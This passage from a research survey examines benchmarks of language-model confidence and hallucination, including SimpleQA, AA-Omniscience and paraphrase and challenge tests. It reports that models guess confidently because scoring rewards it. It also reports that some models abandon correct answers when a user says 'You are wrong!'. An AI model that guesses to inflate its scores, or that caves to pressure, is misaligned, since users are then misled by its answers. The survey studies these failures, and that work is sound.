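$$0.45 \times 0.75^2 + 0.55 \times 0.25^2 = 0.2875,$$

which is worse. The better a model guesses, the more it loses. The human tester got 28% right, close to chance, and so avoided most of this penalty if they also stated about 25%.

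Options can give clues in the other categories too. An early version of the benchmark, *Confidence Bench*, published four sample questions that aren't part of the private set. For the arithmetic question in the table, it offered 83, 84, 85 and 88. The answer has to be a single digit times √456, which is about 21.35, so it can only be 0, 21, 43, 64, 85, 107 and so on. Only 85 is on both lists, so a model can find the answer without working out √867. The private questions may have better wrong options, but outsiders can't check.

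A random draw would solve the problem for unknowable questions. The question writer could roll a four-sided die, record the result and ask the model what it was. Any model would then have exactly a 25% chance of being right. LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues that asks for a person's age at death, does something similar with life tables and covers a much wider range of probabilities.

### What the human comparison adds

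A human baseline can show whether a question set makes everyone overconfident or only models. If people and a model answer the same share of questions correctly, but the people are less confident in their wrong answers, the questions alone can't explain the model's overconfidence.

GRACE's comparison between people and models is unfair because its writers revised clues until GPT-3.5 failed, while making sure that people could still answer. If they had revised clues until people failed, while checking that models could still answer, people rather than models might well have looked overconfident. The players also had an average of 5.5 years of quizbowl experience, so their results don't show how well most people judge their own knowledge.

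ConfidenceBench's comparison is cleaner in one way because the human tester gave percentages on the same scale as the models. With a Brier score of 0.105, the tester was practically level with the two best models. The difference of 0.002 is much smaller than the models' variation from run to run, which was 0.006 for Claude and 0.012 for Gemini. The tester also gained more from varying their confidence than any of the fifteen models did, improving from 0.208 with constant confidence to 0.105.

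But this was a single volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in one session, with a minute for each, and was allowed to use the internet. The models apparently had no search. A search engine and a calculator make it easier both to get answers right and to know which ones are right, because a person can be sure after finding the relevant page and say 25% otherwise. GRACE's results give another reason for caution, since skill varied so much among its players that the choice of people could change who won. The paper's figures for the tester also don't quite agree, since the accuracies by category (88%, 92%, 56% and 28%) average 66%, not 70.5%.

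The early version of the benchmark had 100 questions and a confidence scale from 1 to 10. An answer at full confidence gained 10 points if right and lost 100 if wrong. The human tester scored 397, far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −574 and GPT-4o at −2,038. Models have probably caught up a good deal since then, but the questions and scoring have changed, so comparing the early and later results doesn't show by how much.

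Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B changed less with question difficulty than people's confidence does. The models were less overconfident, and their confidence was more human-like, when the researchers asked for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt. In GRACE and ConfidenceBench, models give their answer and confidence together, which may cause some of the overconfidence recorded.

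### What authors gain by writing for confidence

GRACE's question writers had to consider what a model would infer after each sentence of a question, whereas someone who only wants hard questions can stop once a model gets them wrong. GRACE's questions therefore show how a model's confidence changes as evidence accumulates. Because the answer stays the same throughout a question, a change in confidence can't come from a change of subject.

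Michael and colleagues object that nobody knows how much each added clue changes the difficulty. The Alice Walker question supports their objection, since the mention of Hurston helped people but misled GPT-4. On average, though, accuracy rose steadily for both people and models as clues were added, as the writers intended. The objection matters more for a single question, where a model might have good reason to become less confident after a new clue.

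ConfidenceBench mixes questions on which confident answers are risky with questions that models can answer confidently. This makes it harder for a model to improve its score by lowering its confidence on every question. Doing so would usually make a model look better on GRACE, whose writers deliberately made confident answers risky. On ConfidenceBench, it would lose the model points on the arithmetic questions, which nearly all the models answer well and with justified confidence. But ConfidenceBench has only 50 questions per category, and one author's habits can easily shape all of them.

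Neither set tests whether a person can use a model's confidence, but a later quizbowl contest, QANTA 2026, comes closer. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes a round in which the model only recommends answers and a human captain decides what to submit. The organizers record accuracy, calibration and how often the captain accepts the recommendation. They need all three measures because a model could get more answers accepted just by stating higher confidence.

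## What do benchmarks that let a model decline reveal about its confidence?

When a benchmark lets a model reply "I don't know", the model's choice to answer or decline shows only whether its confidence is above or below a threshold set by the scoring. Similarly, if a quizbowl player who buzzes is playing for points, they must think their chance of being right is above one in three, but the buzz doesn't show how far above.

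### How a penalty sets the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $L$ points. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)L.$$

This is better than the zero for declining when $p$ is greater than $L/(1+L)$. To put the threshold at a chosen confidence $t$, the benchmark's builder therefore sets the penalty to

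$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The last column below gives the expected score of a model that is 80% sure and answers.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | +0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

A builder can get the same effect without penalties by giving $t$ points for declining and nothing for a wrong answer. If declining earns 0.75 of a point, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

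Asking the same question under several penalties narrows down the model's confidence. A model that answers when the penalty is 3 but declines when it is 9 is presumably between 75% and 90% sure. Taken to the limit, this leads back to the Brier score. Suppose declining earns $t$, and a model with confidence $c$ answers whenever $c$ is above $t$. Averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, the model earns $1-(1-c)^2/2$ if its answer is right and $(1-c^2)/2$ if it is wrong. Over a whole question set, that comes to

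$$\frac{1 + \text{accuracy} - \text{Brier}}{2}.$$

For a given set of answers, a better Brier score means better decisions about when to answer, averaged over all thresholds. A benchmark with one penalty tests those decisions at only one threshold.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Plain accuracy doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the confidence threshold for answering is zero and any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the lead author's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guessed on 1,000 such questions would get about three right and score higher on accuracy than a model that declined them all.

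Real models show the same effect. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate than the other model, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores about −56 points per 100 questions and the other model about −5.

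### The flaw in SimpleQA's F-score

Wei and colleagues wanted a single number for SimpleQA that took declining into account. They chose an F-score, the harmonic mean of two percentages: the share of all questions that the model got right and the share of its attempted questions that it got right. With $n$ questions, $a$ attempts and $c$ right answers, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{n+a}.$$

One more attempt adds 1 to $a$ and has probability $p$ of adding 1 to $c$. This raises the F-score on average if $p$ is greater than $c/(n+a)$, which is half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with more than a 20% chance of being right. The threshold is lower for models with lower F-scores, and it never rises above 50%, even for a nearly perfect model.

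For example, a model might know the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and have a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it declines the other 70, its F-score is 46%. If it guesses, it gets about 51 right and 49 wrong, and its F-score rises to 51%. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, guessing would cut its score from 30 to 2.

Wei and colleagues acknowledge a flaw of this kind, which Kalai had pointed out to them, and suggest a fixed penalty as an alternative without the loophole. They didn't report scores on that basis, but their results are detailed enough to work them out for a penalty of 1:

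| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 8.6 | −81.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 8.2 | −14.5 |

The last two models have nearly the same F-score, but one was wrong on 90.5% of the questions and the other on 19.6%. All five totals are negative, so a program that always printed "I don't know" would have scored higher than all five models.

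### Why models guess in the first place

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models state falsehoods partly because of how they are scored and partly because of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

They show that producing only valid statements is at least as hard, in a precise sense, as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Any language model can serve as a classifier if we count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Test this classifier on an even mixture of true statements and random false ones. Apart from some correction terms, which are usually small,

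$$\text{rate of false statements} \ge 2 \times \text{rate of misclassification}.$$

A model that can't tell someone's real birthday from the other 364 dates will produce false birthdays. For facts that follow no pattern, the rate of false statements should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen exactly once in a sample to estimate how often the next one will be new.

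A pretrained model with no information about someone's birthday can have perfectly calibrated token probabilities if it spreads them evenly over the calendar. But when it has to complete "she was born on", it picks one date and is almost always wrong. The reader sees only that date, not the low probability the model assigned to it. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that a model trained not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in its token probabilities. Its stated confidence could still be calibrated, since it could decline to answer or give the date with 0.3% confidence.

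The theory doesn't cover every kind of falsehood. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places in the training text. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent this kind of information badly. That explanation is plausible, but it is separate from the result about rare facts.

Later training could teach a model to decline instead of guessing. But Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give no credit for declining. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, only WildBench gives any. Even under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points out of 10, while an answer with factual errors could get 5 or 6. They conclude that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while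 the main benchmarks reward guessing.

The scoring arithmetic is sound, but it shows only what a model would do if it were trying to maximize its score. It is harder to establish how much benchmarks shape training. Kirichenko and colleagues provide some evidence that they do, having found that the Tülu model declined less readily after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of SimpleQA questions, so developers can evidently train a cautious model even though the usual score penalizes caution.

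### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but stating the scoring rules in each question, which they call an open rubric. Students decide whether to guess in an exam partly based on how many points they would lose for a wrong answer, and an open rubric gives a model the same information. If the stated penalty is zero, the model should always give its best guess, and it should decline more often as the penalty rises.

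A February 2026 test put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models at their default settings. Some prompts contained only the question. Others added that declining would earn 0%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer. This is equivalent to deducting 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer when a right answer earns one point and declining earns none.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice and is then prompted to judge whether the two answers agree. If they don't, the reply becomes "I don't know". The table gives each score in points per 100 questions, first without this check and then with it.

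| Model | Question only, no penalty | Question only, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check cut Gemini's wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also lowered accuracy by ten points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

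With a penalty of 1, describing the scoring in the prompt was enough to raise Grok 4's score from 2 points to 22. With one exception, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. The two small OpenAI models also switched rank. When the prompt said there was no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%.

But the models didn't become cautious enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the prompt had made answering worthwhile only above 75%. This is good evidence of overconfidence. The evidence is somewhat weaker at a penalty of 9, where a score falls below zero once more than 10% of answers are marked wrong,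 and faulty reference answers could account for a fair part of that 10%.

Kalai and colleagues emphasize that the check improved every score once the rubric was stated, including accuracy. But the accuracy gain of one or two points in the third column comes from a different procedure. Declining is pointless without a penalty for errors, so for that condition they replaced the check with a prompt to pick the better of the two answers. The second column also shows that the check helped every model when errors were penalized but the prompt didn't mention it. Penalizing errors is therefore enough to favor the check, and the main reason to state the penalty is to tell the model which threshold to use.

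It is also not certain which model was in the GPT-5 row. The code's instructions, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list GPT-5.2 instead, with the same total cost as the article ($2,778.56).

The article discusses several objections to its proposal. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering, so a test that always states a threshold is unlike ordinary use. A model should also treat inventing an elevator's weight limit as more serious than inventing an acronym's meaning without being told to, and a test that states the penalty doesn't measure whether it does. Finally, three labels leave no room for partial answers. A model that can narrow a birthday to autumn, but not to a day, must either guess a date or get the same mark as a model that can't narrow it at all.

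OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 preprint, rightly stresses that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline when it is uncertain. But a model that declined every question would never hallucinate either, so we also need to know how many questions it declines that it would have answered correctly.

### How AA-Omniscience was built

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, released a benchmark that penalizes wrong answers by default. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Its creators wanted to test knowledge that matters at work rather than the trivia found in many factual sets.

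An automated agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources such as official documentation, then filtered and revised them. One draft question was "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests familiarity with one web page more than knowledge of Python.

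Jackson and colleagues also tested each question on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. As with other filtered sets, this can make a model look more overconfident than it would on a random sample of the same material. They acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might suit models from the same family.

The models have no search or other tools. The prompt requests only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better. Under the scoring rule, answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% sure. A model that took the prompt to mean "answer only if you are nearly certain" would lose points by declining questions it was 70% sure of, so the score depends partly on how a model interprets the prompt.

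Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. A reply of 25 is partially correct, and a reply of 28.0 is incorrect.

### Two measures that can disagree

AA-Omniscience reports accuracy and two other measures. In the formulas, $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, runs from −100 to 100:

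$$\text{Net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't get right:

$$\text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

It is easy to mistake the hallucination rate for the share of a model's answers that are wrong. Compare two models on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
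|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| Model B | 80 | 15 | 5 | 65 | 75% |

Model B gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so a smaller share of its answers are wrong (16% against 25%). Its hallucination rate is still much higher because that rate covers only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Model B has just 20 of those, and it gives a wrong answer to 15 of them instead of declining.

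A perfectly calibrated model can even have a hallucination rate of 100%. If it is 80% sure of every answer and gets 80 out of 100 right, answering every question is its best choice under this scoring, and its net score is 60. But it answered the other 20 questions wrong instead of declining them, so all 20 count as hallucinations. To lower that rate, it would have to decline questions it is 80% likely to get right.

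Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models at the benchmark's launch, and only three had a net score above zero. The table gives four of their results. Figures marked "≈" are inferred from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | ≈ 31% | ≈ 49% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | ≈ 39% | 64% | ≈ 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | ≈ 22% | 26% | ≈ −6 |
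| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | ≈ 49% | 81% | ≈ −10 |

Of these four models, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but had the worst net score. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered far fewer questions correctly, but it scored higher than GPT-5 because it guessed much less often.

A model that declined every question would have had a net score of zero and come fourth out of 36. Jackson and colleagues point this out and add that no real model came close, since the most cautious one declined 58% of questions. They suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to half a point. This would raise the scores of models that answer, but it would also lower the threshold for answering to one in three, which would encourage more guessing. The hallucination rate is even more vulnerable to this problem, because a model that declines everything gets a perfect 0%.

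### The October 2026 revision and the current leaders

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become so easy they no longer separated the models. According to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, most models score lower as a result, but this doesn't mean they got worse.

The revision should change the net score much more than the hallucination rate. If we remove 20 questions that Model A got right, it has 40 right, 20 wrong and 20 declined out of 80. Its net score falls from 40 to 25, but its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because the rate doesn't count right answers. Net scores from before and after the revision therefore aren't comparable.

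On 1 November 2026, a different model led on each measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, with Gemini 4 Carbon next at 11%.

These figures are enough to reconstruct roughly what two of the models did:

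| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | ≈ 59% | ≈ 5% | ≈ 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | ≈ 22% | ≈ 10% | ≈ 69% | 46 |

Claude gets about nine more questions right out of every 100 than Gemini, but also about 17 more wrong, so it scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. At a penalty of 3, Gemini would score about 45 and Claude about 2. Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious. Its net score was outside the top three, so it can't have got more than about 48% of the questions right, however rarely it was wrong.

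The top net score was 4.8 at launch and is now 54 on a version without the easiest questions. Some of this gain must come from greater knowledge, since the best accuracy has risen from 39% to 68%. But knowledge alone doesn't explain Gemini 4 Carbon's wrong-answer rate of 5%. The model must also be much better than the 2025 models at predicting which questions it would get wrong, or at declining to answer when it predicts an error.

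Anthropic uses the same kind of net score, adding one point for a right answer and subtracting one for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues cite its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as a source of the measure. Anthropic has also applied it to 100Q-Hard, an in-house set of difficult factual questions. Kalai and colleagues consider a 50% confidence threshold better than the 0% threshold of plain accuracy, but not right for every use. A doctor checking a dose would want a higher threshold, while someone looking for ideas might accept a lower one.

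### What a single threshold can't show

A model can decline the right questions and still be badly calibrated. For example, it might decline every question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly, and have a 60% chance of being right on each of the others. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, those are the best choices it can make. But if it states 99% confidence in each answer it gives, it is overconfident by 39 percentage points, and its net score is the same as if it had stated 60%.

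Kalai and colleagues describe a model that gets every question wrong and gives each answer 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, but declining to answer would have been more helpful, particularly for people who ignore low-confidence warnings. The researchers therefore object to treating the calibration error reported for Humanity's Last Exam as a measure of hallucination.

A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to confidence. It might have been trained to avoid medical questions or questions about private individuals, even when it knows the answers. On ConfidenceBench, some models refused to quote from books because of copyright. A benchmark that counts every refusal as "not attempted" can't distinguish these cases from refusals caused by low confidence.

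One way to tell whether a model declines because it is unsure or out of habit is to ask the declined questions again and require a guess. The guesses should be much less accurate than the answers it gave the first time if it was unsure, and about as accurate if it declined out of habit.

The SimpleQA experiment allows a rough version of this test. GPT-5-mini normally answered 37% of the questions and got 43% of those right. When the prompt told it to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only about six points, so it got about 9% of the extra questions right. Claude Opus 4.5 got roughly 55% of its voluntary answers right. When it had to guess on the third of the questions it had declined, its overall accuracy rose by nine points, so it got about 27% of those right.

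These percentages are approximate because some answers will have changed between the two runs. But the differences are large, and they suggest that both models mostly declined the questions they were least likely to get right. GPT-5-mini's threshold for answering was too low for a penalty of 1, since fewer than half of its voluntary answers were right.

Asking a model for both a confidence percentage and a decision about whether to answer, under several stated penalties for wrong answers, would be more informative. A model that gives 60% confidence should answer when the penalty is 1 and decline when it is 3 or 9. If it answers in all three cases, either the 60% doesn't reflect its real confidence or the model isn't acting on it.

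## Does stated confidence reflect what the model itself knows?

A model's stated confidence does not necessarily reflect what it knows, even when its calibration scores are good. The model may have learned which subjects are generally hard, or which percentage is usual, without tracking whether it knows a particular answer.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 science questions and 50 of 100 history questions right. It states 90% confidence in every science answer and 50% in every history answer. Its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.74, not far below the 0.79 that Dai and Wang measured for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But anyone who knew the two success rates could assign the same confidences without seeing any answers. Within each subject, AUROC is 0.5, so the stated confidence doesn't help identify which 50 history answers are wrong.

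Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, study programs that read a model's internal signals and predict whether it will answer correctly. They separate information about the model itself from information about the question, such as its subject or format, which any model could use. Format helps predict correctness because even a guesser gets half of all two-option questions right. They estimate how well a program could do from the question alone, subtract that from its actual score, and conclude that existing methods rely heavily on the question.

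The subtraction may be a little too strict. A model that recognizes its own weakness in history has some self-knowledge, but because the subject also predicts those errors, the method attributes the model's accurate confidence to the question. Still, confidence based on shortcuts is likely to become unreliable when the questions change.

Seo and colleagues also object to SelfAware, the early set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The set labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable for every model, regardless of what the model knows about mountains, so declining to answer takes reading comprehension more than self-knowledge.

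Researchers have also looked for self-knowledge by rewording questions, challenging answers, comparing models with each other, and checking what a model says against its internal signals.

### Rewording the question

A model that answers one wording of a question incorrectly and another correctly had some access to the fact. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use this to sort errors in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They took questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, used a language model to help write up to 30 paraphrases of each, and checked that none contained a hint. They combined the paraphrases with several instructions, such as "Provide only the entity/date/name that answers the question", and with five settings for how randomly the model picks its words.

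A question the model fails in its original form gets one of three labels:

| Label | Replies across all wordings and settings |
|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Right at least once |
| Expressed uncertainty | Never right, and unsure at least once |
| Confabulation | Never right and never unsure |

(The first name comes from the Moses illusion.)

About ten paraphrases of each question are enough to produce labels that agree well with those from the full 30, with a kappa of about 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. The labels were also fairly stable under different random settings. Llama 3.1 8B repeated its exact text only 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

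Testing more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, because one right answer is enough for an error to count as a semantic illusion. This makes it easy for the test to credit a model with knowing a fact. A model with an independent 5% chance of guessing right on each paraphrase would do so at least once in 40% of cases with ten paraphrases and 79% with thirty. In the typical semantic illusion, the two main models were right on only 13% and 17% of the paraphrases. Some of these right answers may be lucky guesses, and even a fact the model has stored doesn't justify high confidence if the model gets it right only one time in six.

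One further instruction told the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. With ten paraphrases, it changed the mix of errors a great deal:

| Label | Without this instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

These results don't establish self-knowledge, because the table can't show whether the models admitted doubt more often on the questions they couldn't answer. The models did admit doubt on nearly all the questions they never got right, but a single "I don't know" is enough to move a question out of the confabulation row. A question the model got right even once stays in the top row however often the model says it doesn't know, so the table leaves out any doubt it expressed there. Counting "I don't know" replies on the questions the models normally get right would help to settle this.

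### Detectors that find the errors a reader can already see

Kim and colleagues then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting false answers. Seven of the detectors rely on some measure of uncertainty, and the table gives their average results. A higher score means the detector rates an answer as more likely to be a hallucination.

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
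|---|---|---|---|
| Score, without "I don't know" instruction | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed, without it | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Score, with it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, with it | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors flag expressed uncertainty most readily, but those flags are the least useful, because an answer like "I'm not sure, but maybe 1961" already warns the reader. A detector could get a good overall score mainly from such answers and still miss half of the confident errors. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the three labels separately. They surveyed 24 people who had published papers on hallucination, and 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish it from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

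The share missed varied widely between detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points around the averages. The 50% figure is also based on the few confabulations that remained after the extra instruction. The comparison used only two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

Methods that estimate uncertainty from a model's words were the worst at detecting confabulations, and methods that use its internal states were the best, although the comparison included only two word-based methods. Stated percentages added little to what the words already conveyed. With SimpleQA's confidence prompt, models from several families gave high confidence to wrong answers and close to 0% when they declined to answer.

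A question set for this test needs short, unambiguous answers and about ten checked paraphrases per question. A careless paraphrase can change the question's meaning, and then a different answer is not evidence about the model's knowledge.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

Rewording matters because current models seem to store many more facts than they can produce on request. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) describes WikiProfile, a Google benchmark with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten tasks for each fact. Two tasks test whether the model can complete the fact when given a context like the one in which the fact would have appeared in training. Four require the model to produce the fact in response to different phrasings and directions of questioning. The other four are multiple-choice.

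Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but they couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of them. When the models reasoned before answering, the failures fell to 11% or 12%. Across the models built for reasoning, this step recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't directly recall, and only 5% to 15% of those they hadn't stored.

The surrounding text could also help a model work out a fact it hadn't stored, so the first figure may be somewhat too high. The difference in how much reasoning helped is still good evidence that many of these errors are failures of recall.

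Models had stored rare facts nearly as often as popular ones but had much more trouble recalling them, which complicates the usual explanation of why rare facts are hard. They also found it harder to produce an answer when the question reversed the order in which Wikipedia introduces the two items. For example, a model may answer correctly when asked which award Michio Sugeno won in 2010 (the Rosenblatt Award), but not when asked who won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award. Reversing the order did not make it harder for models to recognize the answer in a list.

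A model may answer one question about a fact correctly and miss another about the same fact, so a calibrated model needs to estimate whether it will get each particular question right. Calderon and Yona measured recall, not stated confidence, but their design would suit a calibration test well. A researcher could ask the model for its confidence on both the original and reversed versions of each question. If accuracy fell from 80% to 50% on the reversed questions while confidence stayed at 80%, the model's confidence would reflect the subject of the question rather than its ability to recall the answer.

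### Challenging the answer

Another approach is to challenge a model's answer and see whether the model keeps it. A model with good self-knowledge should defend the answers it has good reason to believe and reconsider the others.

Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, put 200 mathematics and reasoning questions from the LiveBench benchmark to four models. After each answer, they continued the conversation in three separate ways: replying "Are you sure?", replying "You are wrong!", and asking for a confidence from 1 to 100. The challenges included no argument or new information, and the researchers used them whether the answer was right or wrong.

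| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (lost 2, gained 7) | 166 (lost 14, gained 11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (lost 72, gained 6) | 114 (lost 30, gained 11) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (lost 9, gained 10) | 49 (lost 93, gained 11) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 (lost 6, gained 12) | 77 (lost 14, gained 18) |

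Claude and GPT-5.2 started out almost equally accurate but reacted in opposite ways when challenged. Claude gave up 71% of its right answers when told it was wrong and 7% when asked if it was sure, while GPT-5.2 gave up 23% and 54% in the same two cases. Weak belief in the answers doesn't easily explain this, because a flat contradiction is probably a stronger reason to change one's mind than a polite question. It looks more like a habit of responding to particular phrases. Saadat and Nemzer suspect that training on people's preferences has made some models too deferential.

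The single "robustness score" doesn't show most of these changes. It gives one point for a correct first answer and one for a correct second answer, so it is the average of the two accuracies. A model that loses 50 correct answers and fixes 50 wrong ones scores the same as if it had changed nothing. The separate counts of correct answers lost and gained are much more informative.

The confidence score is also flawed because a model that is more likely right than wrong can raise its score by overstating its confidence, as it can with CalScore, GRACE's measure. A right answer with confidence $x$ earns $x$ points, a wrong one loses $x$, and the total is divided by 200. The last column below shows what each model would have scored by stating 100 every time.

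| Model | Reported score | Score if it always stated 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.7 | 33.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.4 | 31.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −8.9 | −27.0 |

Saadat and Nemzer take Gemini's high score as a sign that it gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones. It may have done so, but it would have got the same score by stating 100 on everything. GPT-5.2 and Claude, in contrast, beat the last column, and with more than half of their answers right they could only do that by being less confident when they were wrong. GPT-5.2's average confidence in its wrong answers can't have been above 71%. (Llama was wrong more often than right, so any lower number would have raised its score.)

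GPT-5.2's stated confidence therefore gave some indication of which answers were right, even though the model changed more than half of its right answers after the first expression of doubt. A question-by-question comparison would show whether these were the ones it had given the lowest confidence, but the paper reports confidence and changed answers only separately.

These results may not carry over to factual questions. A model can check its arithmetic by redoing the calculation, but it can't check a date that way. A factual version would need a fair number of both questions that each model gets right and questions that it gets wrong, to test whether it keeps correct answers and fixes incorrect ones. It should also include a neutral second prompt, such as "Please give your answer again", because some answers will change by chance. The mathematics benchmark has no such control, although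 Gemini's small losses suggest that chance explains little of the change in Claude's and GPT-5.2's results.

### Comparing a model's confidence with other models' confidence

A model that knows something about its own abilities should predict its own successes better than it predicts another model's. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (Moran and Whiting, 2026) tested this with 20 models and six benchmarks in general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming.

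The researchers asked the models to reply true or false rather than give a percentage. On a general-knowledge question, for instance, the prompt asked whether the model thought it could answer correctly without further information. The researchers separately recorded whether it did answer correctly. They then took the models in pairs and compared, on every question, which model was more confident and which did better.

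Write $c_A$ and $c_B$ for the two models' confidence (1 for yes, 0 for no) and $y_A$ and $y_B$ for their results (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The covariance of the two differences shows what this comparison picks up:

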